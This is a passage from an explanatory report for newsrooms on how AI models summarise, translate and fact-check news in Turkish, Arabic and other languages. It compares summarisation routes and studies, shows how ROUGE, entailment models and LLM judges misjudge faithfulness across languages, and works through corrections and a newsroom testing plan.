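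Several of these changes depend on very little text. In the example about a number, only the suffix *-ye* distinguishes a fall to 20% from a fall by 20%. If a reservoir was half full, the first leaves it at 20% of capacity and the second at 40%. The two Arabic months are literally "the first Tishrin" and "the second Tishrin", so confusing "first" with "second" moves an event by a month. Such errors can have serious consequences. Respond Crisis Translation reports that authorities often deny asylum applications because of "inconsistencies" that machine translation introduced.

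The loaded term is harder to translate because no English version is neutral. Turkish officials use *etkisiz hale getirildi* for people who have died, surrendered or been captured. Translating it as "killed" is therefore more specific than the original, while "neutralised" keeps a euphemism that many English readers will take to mean "killed". Replacing "terrorists" with "militants" removes the officials' judgement, but also hides that they made it. It is safer to keep the attribution: "The ministry said it had 'neutralised' five people it described as terrorists."

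The route from an English article to a Korean summary can change how firmly the summary states an accusation. Ryu and colleagues compared three Korean summaries of one English article, all by the same model. The reference summary said that a man faced an allegation of manipulating a Wikipedia profile and called it false. When the model translated the article first, the summary said that sanctions had followed "due to manipulation", which presents the manipulation as fact. When it summarised first, the summary said that someone had "officially accused" him. The direct summary was closest to the reference, saying that suspicions had arisen and that he denied them. This is only one example, but all three summaries read like normal news copy, and nothing in the Korean would alert a reader who hadn't seen the article to a change in meaning.

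### The Turkish suffix *-miş*

The *-miş* in *görmüş*, as in *boşalmış*, typically marks what the speaker heard or inferred. *Gördü*, "saw", typically suggests that the speaker witnessed the event or vouches for the statement. English has no such suffix, so a translator has to add a word such as "reportedly" or leave the distinction out. Such words are among the first that people cut when they shorten a text.

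But a program can't simply add "reportedly" to every *-miş*, because the suffix also marks inference and its use depends on context. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that attributed second-hand news to a trusted source, such as a text message from the council, or a less trusted one, such as a neighbour. Of the answers that used one of the two suffixes, 32% had *-miş* when the source was trusted and 48% when it was less trusted. The suffix therefore carries some information about how much the speaker trusts the source, as well as how the speaker got the news.

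Distinctions can also disappear when models write in Turkish. Karakaş and Şimşek gave similar sentences to ten open models. In the main test, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, used *-miş* in only 1.5% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 11.1% for less trusted ones. People also used the suffix more for less trusted sources, but their starting rate was much higher. Other models showed no clear difference, and one, Orbita, used *-miş* less for the less trusted sources. If these models also avoid the suffix when they summarise, a Turkish summary of an English rumour could sound like a confirmed report.

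Losing the suffix does little harm if the sentence still begins "according to the lady next door". If the summary also drops that phrase, the reader can't tell that the statement is hearsay. Asking a model to name the source of every disputed statement is therefore a better safeguard than relying on the suffix. The models tested were mostly small, some of them specially adapted to Turkish, and a leading model of late 2026 may handle the suffix much better.

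### What linguists found in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

Some changes leave every statement accurate but make the text less useful or give it a different slant. Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation checked for such changes, as well as for language mistakes, in their 2025 tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. All three models gave worse answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish than in English. Experts wrote 120 prompts based on topics refugees and asylum seekers ask about, including healthcare, legal procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of the answers, and Taraaz has published these evaluations as *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)*.

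The linguists judged whether the answers were linguistically accurate, specific to the person's situation, practical, fair and suitable in tone. The gaps with English in accuracy, tone and empathy were largest in Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and some of the Kurdish answers were complete nonsense.

Safety warnings also varied by language. In one scenario, an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss asked for help that didn't involve seeing a doctor. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them, pointed out how serious the symptoms were and recommended medical care. It never refused in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. The Arabic answer didn't contain the warning, so an English-speaking editor wouldn't learn of the omission even from a perfect translation.

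Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models under test, also served as an LLM judge of the same answers. The linguists found differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while the judge found them in 159. In several cases, the judge wrongly reported that an answer contained a safety disclaimer.

These tests show that a model can change its advice and tone depending on the language, and newsrooms should look for the same changes in summaries. The tests don't measure how often a translated summary departs from its source, because the models answered questions and had no document to summarise. In *Don't Trust the Salt*, a February 2026 essay, Roya Pakzad of Taraaz warns that the language of a model's instructions can change the slant of a summary.

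### From CrossSum to current models

Early research on cross-lingual summarisation mostly covered English and Chinese, and some of it found that direct summarisation beat the two-step routes. In *CrossSum*, Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to many more languages with data from the BBC, which often covers the same events in several languages. They matched articles in one language with the summaries of similar articles in another, producing 1.68 million pairs in more than 1,500 language combinations.

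Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a single model to summarise text in any of the languages they studied directly into any other, and compared it with summarising first and translating afterwards. On a measure of how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the reference, the direct model averaged 8.15 and the two-step method 5.03. The two-step method did well in high-resource languages but poorly in lower-resource ones, and the researchers attribute the poor results to the translation program.

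This was an advantage for direct summarisation in 2021, but shared words aren't evidence that the summaries were more faithful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also introduced a score that compares meaning across languages. They acknowledge that the program behind it doesn't penalise mismatched numbers, so a summary with 13% instead of 31% could score almost as well as a correct one.

Some of the pairs are mismatched. Human checkers accepted 95.67% of a sample as summaries of the same article, but *Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Pernes, Correia and Mendes, 2024) describes mismatches as frequent. Both can be true, because an error rate of 4.33% would mean about 73,000 wrong pairs in the whole collection. Even a correct pair can teach a model to add details, because the Arabic summary may mention something that only the Arabic article reported.

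Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, found signs of this problem when they trained models on CrossSum and seven other collections. Their test covered summaries within and between six languages, but not Arabic or Turkish. People then looked for four kinds of error in 100 summaries from each of five systems:

| System | Unsupported events | Wrong details | Contradicted actions | Wrong names |
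|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B, fine-tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |

Because one summary can contain several kinds of error, the number of GPT-4 summaries with at least one error could be anywhere from 8 to 19. Fine-tuning made both open models invent more events and get more details wrong. Yet the fine-tuned Vicuna scored 38.0 for words shared with the reference summaries, compared with 25.7 for GPT-4, so a newsroom that chose between them by word overlap would have picked the less faithful system. Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the reference summaries added background information that wasn't in the articles, and that the fine-tuned models learned to do the same.

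Training data remains a weak point for lower-resource languages. *Cross Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi* (2026) describes training data for Marathi-to-English summarisation that was made partly by machine translation. It tests the translation program by translating text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. It describes the match in wording as moderate and the check as no substitute for an evaluation of the summaries. This check can also miss mistakes. If a program translates *başkan* as "president" where it means "mayor", translating "president" back into Turkish may well give *başkan* again.

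### When direct summarisation does better

The comparison by Ryu and colleagues is the most useful one for current practice because it tests all three routes with recent models. They took 200 English news articles with summaries written by experts and had four open models produce summaries in 24 languages. An LLM judge scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including consistency with the article, which is close to faithfulness. These are the consistency scores for English, Turkish and Arabic:

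| Model | English | Turkish: summarise, then translate | Turkish: translate, then summarise | Turkish: direct | Arabic: summarise, then translate | Arabic: translate, then summarise | Arabic: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4.42 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 3.23 |
| Tiny Aya Global (3.35B) | 4.46 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.04 | 4.11 | 4.17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.80 | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.40 |
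| gpt-oss-20b | 4.61 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 3.78 | 4.12 |

Ryu and colleagues conclude that direct summarisation generally does better with larger or more multilingual models. For Turkish and Arabic, the advantage is tiny. With Qwen3.5 9B, the best Turkish route beats the worst by 0.09 points, but is still 0.52 points below English. With gpt-oss-20b, the largest model, summarising first did slightly better than direct summarisation. The choice of model matters much more than the choice between these two routes.

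Translating the article before summarising it was clearly worse with gpt-oss-20b. With Tiny Aya in Khmer, it gave a consistency score of 2.01, compared with 4.43 for direct summaries. The researchers suggest that translation errors carry over into the summary. Another possible cause is the limit on output length, which was 1,024 tokens for Tiny Aya and the smaller Qwen. A translated news article could easily exceed that in a script that the tokeniser splits heavily, so the model would be summarising an article with its end cut off. A newsroom without such a limit might get better results.

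When models summarise directly in another language, they don't seem to summarise in English internally and then translate. Ryu and colleagues estimated which word each model would produce if it stopped at each of its layers, the successive stages of processing. In Qwen3.5 9B, words in the target language and words from the reference summary both became much more likely around layer 29, and invented details appeared at about the same point. The researchers then pushed the smaller Qwen's internal state towards its state when summarising in English. This raised its consistency score for direct Arabic summaries from 3.23 to 3.35, still below both two-step routes, and lowered the Georgian score from 1.34 to 1.19.

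In lower-resource languages, the best method depended on the model. Averaged over Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.50 when it summarised in English first and 3.28 when it wrote directly, while Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.02 and 4.08 respectively. Some of the scores are hard to believe. The judge rated Tiny Aya's direct summaries almost as faithful to the article in Khmer (4.43) as in English (4.46), and much more faithful than in Turkish. It may have been worse at finding mistakes in Khmer.

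The case against going through English is stronger when the article and the summary are in the same lower-resource language, because the text is translated twice and its meaning can change each time. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) tested translating an article into English, summarising it and translating the summary back. On a measure of word overlap, this method scored at most 15.3 in Amharic and 13.6 in Sorani Kurdish, while the best language model that skipped translation scored 21.8 and 21.9. However, that model may simply have been stronger, and word overlap doesn't measure faithfulness.

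How much a text is compressed may matter more than the route by which it is summarised and translated. Fahimi and colleagues found that scores for avoiding hallucination stayed between 9.95 and 10 out of 10 in all ten languages they tested, but fell to between 3.6 and 7.0 when models summarised texts in groups, which compressed them severely. A one-sentence summary in any language often has no room for attributions such as "according to the ministry".

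For Turkish and Arabic, a newsroom with a strong multilingual model can reasonably start with direct summaries, which take one step and avoid translating the whole article. The evidence is thinnest for turning a Turkish, Arabic or Pashto article into an English summary, which many newsrooms need to do. Ryu and colleagues started from English articles, and none of these studies had people count the errors that current leading models make when summarising into English.

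Until someone does, the languages the staff read are a better basis for the choice than differences of a tenth of a point. If a bilingual editor can compare the article with the English summary, summarising directly into English leaves only one text to check. If the only reviewer reads Turkish but little English, summarising in Turkish first at least lets that person correct the summary before it is translated.

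## Whether automatic scoring can be trusted outside English

Most newsrooms cannot pay people to check every automated summary against its source, so they are likely to use software to score the summaries. A program can count the words that a summary shares with one written by a person, test whether each sentence follows from the source, or use a language model to rate the summary. All of these methods make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so a comparison between two languages can give the higher score to the one with the worse summaries.

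### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the most common word-overlap score, compares a summary with a reference summary that a person wrote of the same article. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

ROUGE does not use the source document. If the reference is "The reservoir is at 31%" and the summary is "The reservoir is at 13%", four of the five words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.80, despite a serious error. "Dam now 31% full" is correct but shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 0.22.

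Scores that count shared words, such as ROUGE, work less well in languages with many word forms. In English, "from our reservoirs" and "from the reservoirs" share two words out of three. In Turkish, each phrase is a single word, and *barajlarımızdan* and *barajlardan* don't match. Arabic attaches short words such as "to" and "the" to the noun, so *al-wazīr* ("the minister") and *lil-wazīr* ("to the minister") don't match either. A stemmer can cut words down to a common stem before counting, but if it removed Turkish verb endings, *boşaldı* ("it emptied") and *boşalmadı* ("it did not empty") would count as the same word. Ryu and colleagues add that many languages have no well-established tokeniser and that the multilingual version of ROUGE supports only some languages.

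*Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (2021) compared ROUGE-1 with people's ratings of coverage, which is how much of the reference's content a summary includes. For two older summarisers, the correlation averaged 0.71 and 0.73 over eight languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. These early results were encouraging, but the test was easy because coverage is close to what ROUGE counts. In 2024, Forde and colleagues had people compare summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian, and found that the standard automatic scores were unreliable in English and even less reliable in the other two languages.

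Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, tested eight languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both old models now, summarised about 400 news articles in each. The researchers deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, and people rated them all for coherence and completeness. These are some of the correlations between automatic scores and those ratings:

| Score | Turkish: coherence | Turkish: completeness | Arabic: coherence | Arabic: completeness | Hebrew: coherence | Hebrew: completeness |
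|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, with words split into pieces | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| COMET, a model trained to rate translations | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Mondshine and colleagues group Arabic with Hebrew and report that ROUGE correlates negatively with people's ratings in such languages, but the negative figures in their table come from Hebrew. In Arabic, ROUGE was nearly useless but not misleading. Splitting words into pieces before counting greatly improved the Hebrew results, but it made little difference in Arabic and slightly lowered the Turkish results, so it doesn't help in every language.

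Surprisingly, ROUGE-L tracked coherence better in Turkish than in Arabic or Hebrew. This may be because of how the researchers made some of the summaries incoherent. They replaced verbs with their dictionary forms, a mistake current models seldom make. In Turkish, this strips off long endings and changes the whole word, so a metric that counts matching words is bound to give a lower score.

Even a correlation of 0.34 means ROUGE accounts for only about 12% of the variation in people's ratings. The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal, particularly in Turkish and Arabic, which limits how closely any score could match their ratings. None of these ratings measured faithfulness directly. ROUGE can detect that a summariser has stopped working altogether, but not whether a summary is faithful to its source.

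### Testing whether the source supports a sentence

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, a program pairs the source with each sentence of the summary and counts how many follow from the source. For example, "There will be no cuts" doesn't follow from a bulletin saying that a utility "plans no cuts before October", regardless of how many words the two share. This method comes much closer to measuring faithfulness than ROUGE does, and it needs no reference summary.

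Developers usually train these models on pairs of short sentences, but a sentence in a summary may combine facts from three paragraphs. MiniCheck, a newer program of this type, is trained to compare a claim with a whole document, but all its training data is in English.

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, looked for a way to train a judge for other languages without paying for human labels. Their method, STEMF, repeats these steps:

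1. A language model summarises an article, which gives an example that is probably faithful.
2. The model rewrites the article so that it contradicts the original, then summarises the rewritten version. This second summary reads well but is probably unfaithful to the original article.
3. The judge in training receives the original article and one sentence from either summary. It explains whether the sentence is faithful and gives a label.
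4. The researchers keep the explanations that lead to the expected label and train the judge on them.

Each round trains the judge on about 1,000 articles. As with mFACT, nobody checks the labels, so some of the sentences labelled "faithful" may contain errors.

Alfano and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the faithful sentences that a judge accepts and the unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for news summaries, with judges built on 2024 models:

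| Judge | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with STEMF | 86.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B with STEMF | 86.8% | 72.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.5% | 76.7% |

All six did between 11 and 15 points worse in Arabic than in English. The Arabic and English summaries came from different collections, so the Arabic ones may have been harder to judge. STEMF helped the weaker Qwen model a great deal in Arabic but did not help Gemma, and a much larger model without special training did better than both. The study did not include Turkish.

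Training only on English examples worked best, with an average gain of 7.8 points across the test languages, compared with 6.2 for a mixture of seven languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. This is convenient for newsrooms because English examples are the easiest to produce. Including a language in the training helped only if the model was already good at it. Translating everything into English before judging it worked less well. On answers based on Wikipedia articles, translation lowered Gemma's score by 5.4 points in Spanish and 2.6 in German, although all four models tested this way improved in Hindi, by up to 4.1 points.

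A judge with a balanced accuracy of 72.7% can greatly overstate the error rate when most sentences are good. If it is right about 72.7% of both good and bad sentences, and 100 sentences out of 1,000 are bad, it flags 73 of the bad ones and 246 of the good ones. The reported error rate is then 32%, when the true rate is 10%, and more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

### One set of summaries, two error rates

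An LLM judge is usually a general model given written instructions. It reads the source and the summary, then returns a score, a label or an explanation. It doesn't need a reference summary or special training, and it can handle rewording. But how it scores depends on the model used, as the Bangla test in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* shows.

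In that test, GPT-5.2 flagged unsupported content in none of the 1,000 summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it in 25.5%. GPT-5.2 gave the summaries an average faithfulness score of 9.64 out of 10, and Claude gave them 7.82. Five of the paper's authors then checked 200 of the summaries in a blind test, including 100 that the two judges had agreed on and 100 that they had disagreed on. On the disputed summaries, the human raters agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so a rater must sometimes have counted as agreeing with both.

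On the narrower question of whether a summary contained unsupported content, Claude agreed with the human raters 82% of the time and GPT-5.2 41%. GPT-5.2 never flagged anything, so the raters must have found unsupported content in the other 59%. That rate can't be applied to the full 1,000 summaries, because half of the 200 in the sample were disputed, but it does rule out GPT-5.2's figure of zero. Claude's figure of 25.5% is more believable, but this sample doesn't confirm it.

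The paper also averages the two judges' results, which gives 12.8%. If one judge can't detect the errors, averaging only halves the other's count. A second judge is useful for showing that there is a problem, but people then have to find out which judge is right.

### The same rules in English and Farsi

An LLM judge's score can change depending on whether its instructions are in English or in the language of the text. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested this effect in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the same 30 questions about asylum in English and in Farsi. Three automatic graders then scored the answers against a set of rules, once with the rules in English and once in Farsi. The study didn't test summaries, but its graders work in the same way as LLM judges of summaries.

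Glider, a model built for grading, was the least stable. On a scale from 0 to 4, its two scores for the same answer differed by at least 2 points in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. It also criticised answers for terms they didn't contain. GPT-5-nano, a small general model that gave only a pass or a fail, changed its decision in 10% to 21% of cases.

FlowJudge, another grading model, looked far steadier, with large differences in at most 3% of cases. But it gave nearly everything high marks, so it had little room to vary. A Farsi speaker who has worked on migration rated the same answers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The FlowJudge scores here are those with English rules:

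| Model that wrote the answers | Person: English | Person: Farsi | FlowJudge: English | FlowJudge: Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human rater found the Farsi answers worse than the English ones for all three models, but FlowJudge scored the Farsi answers higher for two of them. The exact gaps are uncertain because the comparison used one human rater and 30 questions per language, but a newsroom that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that Mistral Small was safer in Farsi than in English.

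The graders also marked laws and contact details as accurate without any means of looking them up. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 workshop where 35 people compared graders that could search the web with graders that couldn't. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. Of the graders that could search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every run and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did. Search matters for grading factuality but not faithfulness, which requires only the document the grader already has.

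### A judge that marks something else

A judge model can also work as intended and still give misleading scores. Shah's edits to the evidence cut Llama 3.1 8B's English accuracy from 80.0% to 16.8%, but the average score DeepSeek R1 gave the model's explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25.

Shah suggests that automatic judging underestimates the damage. The scoring scheme probably accounts for much of the difference. Three of the five criteria concern political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, which altering a date in an article barely affects. The judge also had to assess only how well the model used the evidence it was given, so an explanation that closely follows an altered article deserves a good mark even if the verdict is false. The score was therefore closer to a measure of faithfulness to the evidence, while accuracy measured factuality. An editor would be badly wrong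 to read "15.5 out of 25" as a sign that most verdicts are still right.

Shah also rated 60 of the explanations, 15 in each language, before seeing the judges' scores. These ratings correlated strongly with the scores from DeepSeek R1 (0.82) and GPT-4.1 (0.88). But when the evidence was heavily altered, DeepSeek scored 2.5 points more generously than Shah in English and 1.6 points more harshly in German. A judge can rank explanations much as a person would and still score leniently in one language and strictly in another. Ryu and colleagues collected 20 judgements per summary to reduce random variation, but repetition can't remove a consistent bias of this kind.

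### When the worse language looks better

To see how such a bias affects error rates, suppose a newsroom has 10,000 summaries in English, with a true error rate of 10%, and 10,000 in Turkish, with a true error rate of 15%. The judge catches 80% of the bad summaries in English but only 50% in Turkish, and it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones in both.

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 1,000 | 1,500 |
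| Bad summaries flagged | 800 | 750 |
| Good summaries wrongly flagged | 450 | 425 |
| All flagged summaries | 1,250 | 1,175 |
| Reported error rate | 12.5% | 11.75% |

Turkish has half as many errors again as English, but its reported rate is lower, because the judge misses so many of them.

The newsroom can correct this if it knows two properties of the judge in each language. Sensitivity is the share of bad summaries that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes. The reported rate consists of correct flags and false alarms:

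reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. For Turkish, it is (0.1175 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0675 / 0.45, or 15%.

The precision that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used in their correction changes when errors become more or less common. Sensitivity and specificity don't automatically change with error frequency, but they do change with the type of error. A judge that spots invented names may miss wrong inferences, so figures measured on one summariser may not hold for another that makes different mistakes.

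The formula also fails when a judge is no better than chance, because the denominator is then zero and no correction can recover the true rate. GPT-5.2 never flagged anything in Bangla, for example, so its sensitivity was 0 and its specificity was 1. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge reported 3% in Turkish, the result would be about −4%, which would mean either that the error rate is very low or that the estimate of specificity is wrong for these summaries.

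### Finding the words that are wrong

Span-level detection marks the exact words that are wrong, whereas a flag on a whole 200-word summary leaves an editor to search for the error. The largest multilingual test of span-level detection was Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which 43 teams marked errors in answers written in 14 languages, including Arabic and Farsi but not Turkish.

Annotators marked the passages in each answer that were wrong, but they often disagreed about where an error began and ended. The organisers therefore kept two sets of labels, according to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a report by one of the teams. Hard labels cover the passages that more than half of the annotators marked, and soft labels cover those that at least one marked. The main score is intersection over union, which *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) defines as the number of characters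 that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. A second score measures whether the system is more confident about passages that more annotators marked.

In the sentence "The reservoir fell to 31% on 5 August", only the date is wrong. People mark "5 August", which is 8 characters long. A system that marks "on 5 August" scores 8/11, or 0.73, and one that marks the whole sentence scores 8/37, or 0.22. An editor would find the error from either mark, but much faster from the shorter one.

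The best system in Spanish scored 0.53, according to ODESIA's results page, *Mu-SHROOM, the Multilingual Shared Task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes* (2025). That could mean it marked most answers roughly correctly, or that it marked half of them perfectly and the rest uselessly. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) trained a small entailment model on 400 artificial examples, and it scored far lower, at 0.032 in English. A successor, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), applies the same kind of character-level scoring to models that describe images.

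Mu-SHROOM's data is a poor test of false alarms, because nearly every answer contains an error. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) used it for the simpler task of detecting whether an answer contains any error. For Arabic answers by Qwen 2.5, all four detection methods had an AUC between 35% and 49%. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen answer with an error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen error-free one, so guessing gives 50%. But only 7 of the 150 Arabic answers were error-free, far too few to conclude that the methods fail in Arabic or to estimate specificity.

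In September, *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) described HalluScoring, an Arabic competition with a better mixture. Part of its data includes spans, but the competition doesn't score them. In the first task, a system reads a question and a model's answer and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. There is no source document, so the task tests factuality. The rules allowed only open models with up to 13 billion parameters and no web search.

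The winning system on new questions had an AUC of 94.1% on the development data, which teams could use to refine their systems, and 77.2% on the hidden test. The test questions were harder, since they all came from a set that researchers had chosen because models tend to get them wrong. The winner's more elaborate method scored only 0.8 points higher than one of the organisers' simple baselines, which reached 76.4%. In a separate test on answers by models that the detectors hadn't seen in training, the best AUC was 76.7%. The system that had led on the development data, with 83.3%, fell to 72.0%. A detector will therefore probably do worse on a newsroom's own material than in the developer's report.

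A second task added six possible answers and also asked systems to choose the correct one. On general knowledge, the winner scored 85.7% when it could see the options while looking for hallucinations and 83.5% when it couldn't. The next best system scored 79.6% with the options and 64.4% without them. Most detectors did better when they had something to compare the answer with, which is a reason to expect better results from judges of summaries, since they always have the source.

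### What a judge can be used for

The Turkish judge in the example above is weak, but it would still help an editor decide what to read first. Of the 1,175 summaries it flags, 750 (64%) are bad, compared with 15% of all summaries. It would not justify publishing the rest unread, because 750 of the 8,825 unflagged summaries (about 8.5%) are also bad.

A judge can also compare two versions of a tool in one language if it detects both versions' errors equally well. Comparing languages or publishing an error rate requires the correction, and therefore human labels in each language. Existing collections can help a newsroom reject bad judges early. *Metal* (2024) offers 1,000 summaries in ten languages with ratings by native speakers, and *SEAHORSE*, by Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues, offers 96,000 rated summaries. But these summaries come from older models, and the ratings may have been in a judge's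 training data.

The number of human labels needed depends on how the automatic scores will be used. If people label 100 random Turkish summaries and find 15 bad ones, an estimate that the automatic judge catches 50% of bad summaries could be off by 25 points in either direction. A sample of this size is enough to detect a judge that flags nothing or to decide which summaries to read first, but it is too small for correcting the judge's estimate of how many summaries are bad.

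With 400 labels, about 60 summaries are bad and 340 good, so sensitivity is accurate to within about 13 points and specificity to within about 2. The corrected Turkish error rate would be 15%, give or take 6 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,600 labels. Mondshine and colleagues also arrive at about 400 samples per language, as the minimum for detecting a correlation between automatic scores and human ratings. About 400 labels is a sensible minimum for any judge whose figures a newsroom intends to quote.

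Counting the errors in those 400 labelled summaries gives an error rate of 15%, give or take 3.5 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's estimate. A newsroom that can label 400 summaries therefore doesn't need a judge to estimate the error rate for a single batch. The judge is useful for scoring later batches that nobody has time to label. The correction holds only as long as the summariser, the judge and its instructions stay the same.

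## Testing and correcting a system before a newsroom uses it

Published scores don't show how a current tool will handle this month's rumours in one town, so a newsroom has to test the tool itself. Dungee (2026), in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, reports that researchers have written a great deal about how journalists use AI but little about how newsrooms should evaluate it.

A hypothetical newsroom in Gaziantep, a Turkish city near the Syrian border, publishes in Turkish, Arabic and English and receives about 60 posts a day from readers. It is considering a tool that searches for evidence about a post, gives a verdict and summarises the evidence in two sentences in the post's language. One test can therefore cover both claim verification and summarisation.

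### Fixing the task and the serious errors

The newsroom first writes down what goes into the tool, what comes out and who acts on it. Here, a post goes in exactly as the reader sent it, and an editor decides whether to publish the answer.

How the newsroom words the task also matters. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact explains in *How AI can help fact checkers* (February 2025) that it asks language models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing. It never asks them whether a claim is true, because the answer depends on knowledge outside the text. Models have improved since then and many can search the web, but it is still useful to separate questions about a text from questions about whether its claims are true. The Gaziantep newsroom can require the tool to base each verdict on documents it has found and can show, so that an editor can check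 how it compared the claim with them.

For a list of possible errors, the newsroom can start with the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and EBU produced alongside their study of AI assistants. It describes 38 kinds of failure, with examples from the broadcasters' reviewers, and gives short checklists of "what good looks like". In one example, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a Czech politician gave that opinion.

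Thirty-eight categories are too many for a small team to apply consistently. The toolkit treats an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user, and the newsroom can use the same standard to choose four serious errors:

- a wrong verdict
- an allegation or opinion presented as fact, or credited to the wrong person
- a wrong name, number or date
- an answer in the wrong language

The editors record clumsy wording in a separate column. Before they see any results, they also decide that no more than 5% of answers in any language may contain a serious error before review. They set this limit in advance because it is tempting to change it afterwards.

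### Why not use an existing benchmark?

Using existing Arabic tests would save work, but some of their questions are faulty, which can make a good model look bad. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues audited 14 test collections for QIMMA, a public ranking of Arabic models (*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Two large open models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3, scored each item against ten criteria. Native speakers then reviewed every item that either model had scored below 7 or that the two had scored very differently.

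Outside the coding tasks, the reviewers discarded 588 of 52,235 items, or about 1.1%. Of these, 436 came from a single collection, ArabicMMLU, where the reviewers discarded more than 80% of the items in some school subjects. Some questions had a wrong answer marked as correct or an answer key that pointed to a nonexistent option. Others had unreadable text or referred to a missing table. In a test of cultural knowledge, some answers marked as correct were national stereotypes. The coding tasks were originally in English, and the team reworded the Arabic instructions in 88% of one set and 81% of the other. People checked only the items that the models had flagged, so more faults may remain.

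*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 27 test safety, such as whether a model produces or detects harmful text, and ten test general abilities. The review doesn't address fact-checking directly, but the gaps in coverage it found would matter to a newsroom too. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consisted entirely of native data, and 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for dialect or for mixing languages within a sentence.

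Mustafa and Wu also show that an average score can hide large differences between languages. WildGuard, a 2024 model for detecting harmful content, had an F1 score of 78.89% in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32% in Tamil, which people there also speak. The average of the two, about 41%, is far from the score in either language.

### Native posts and a parallel set

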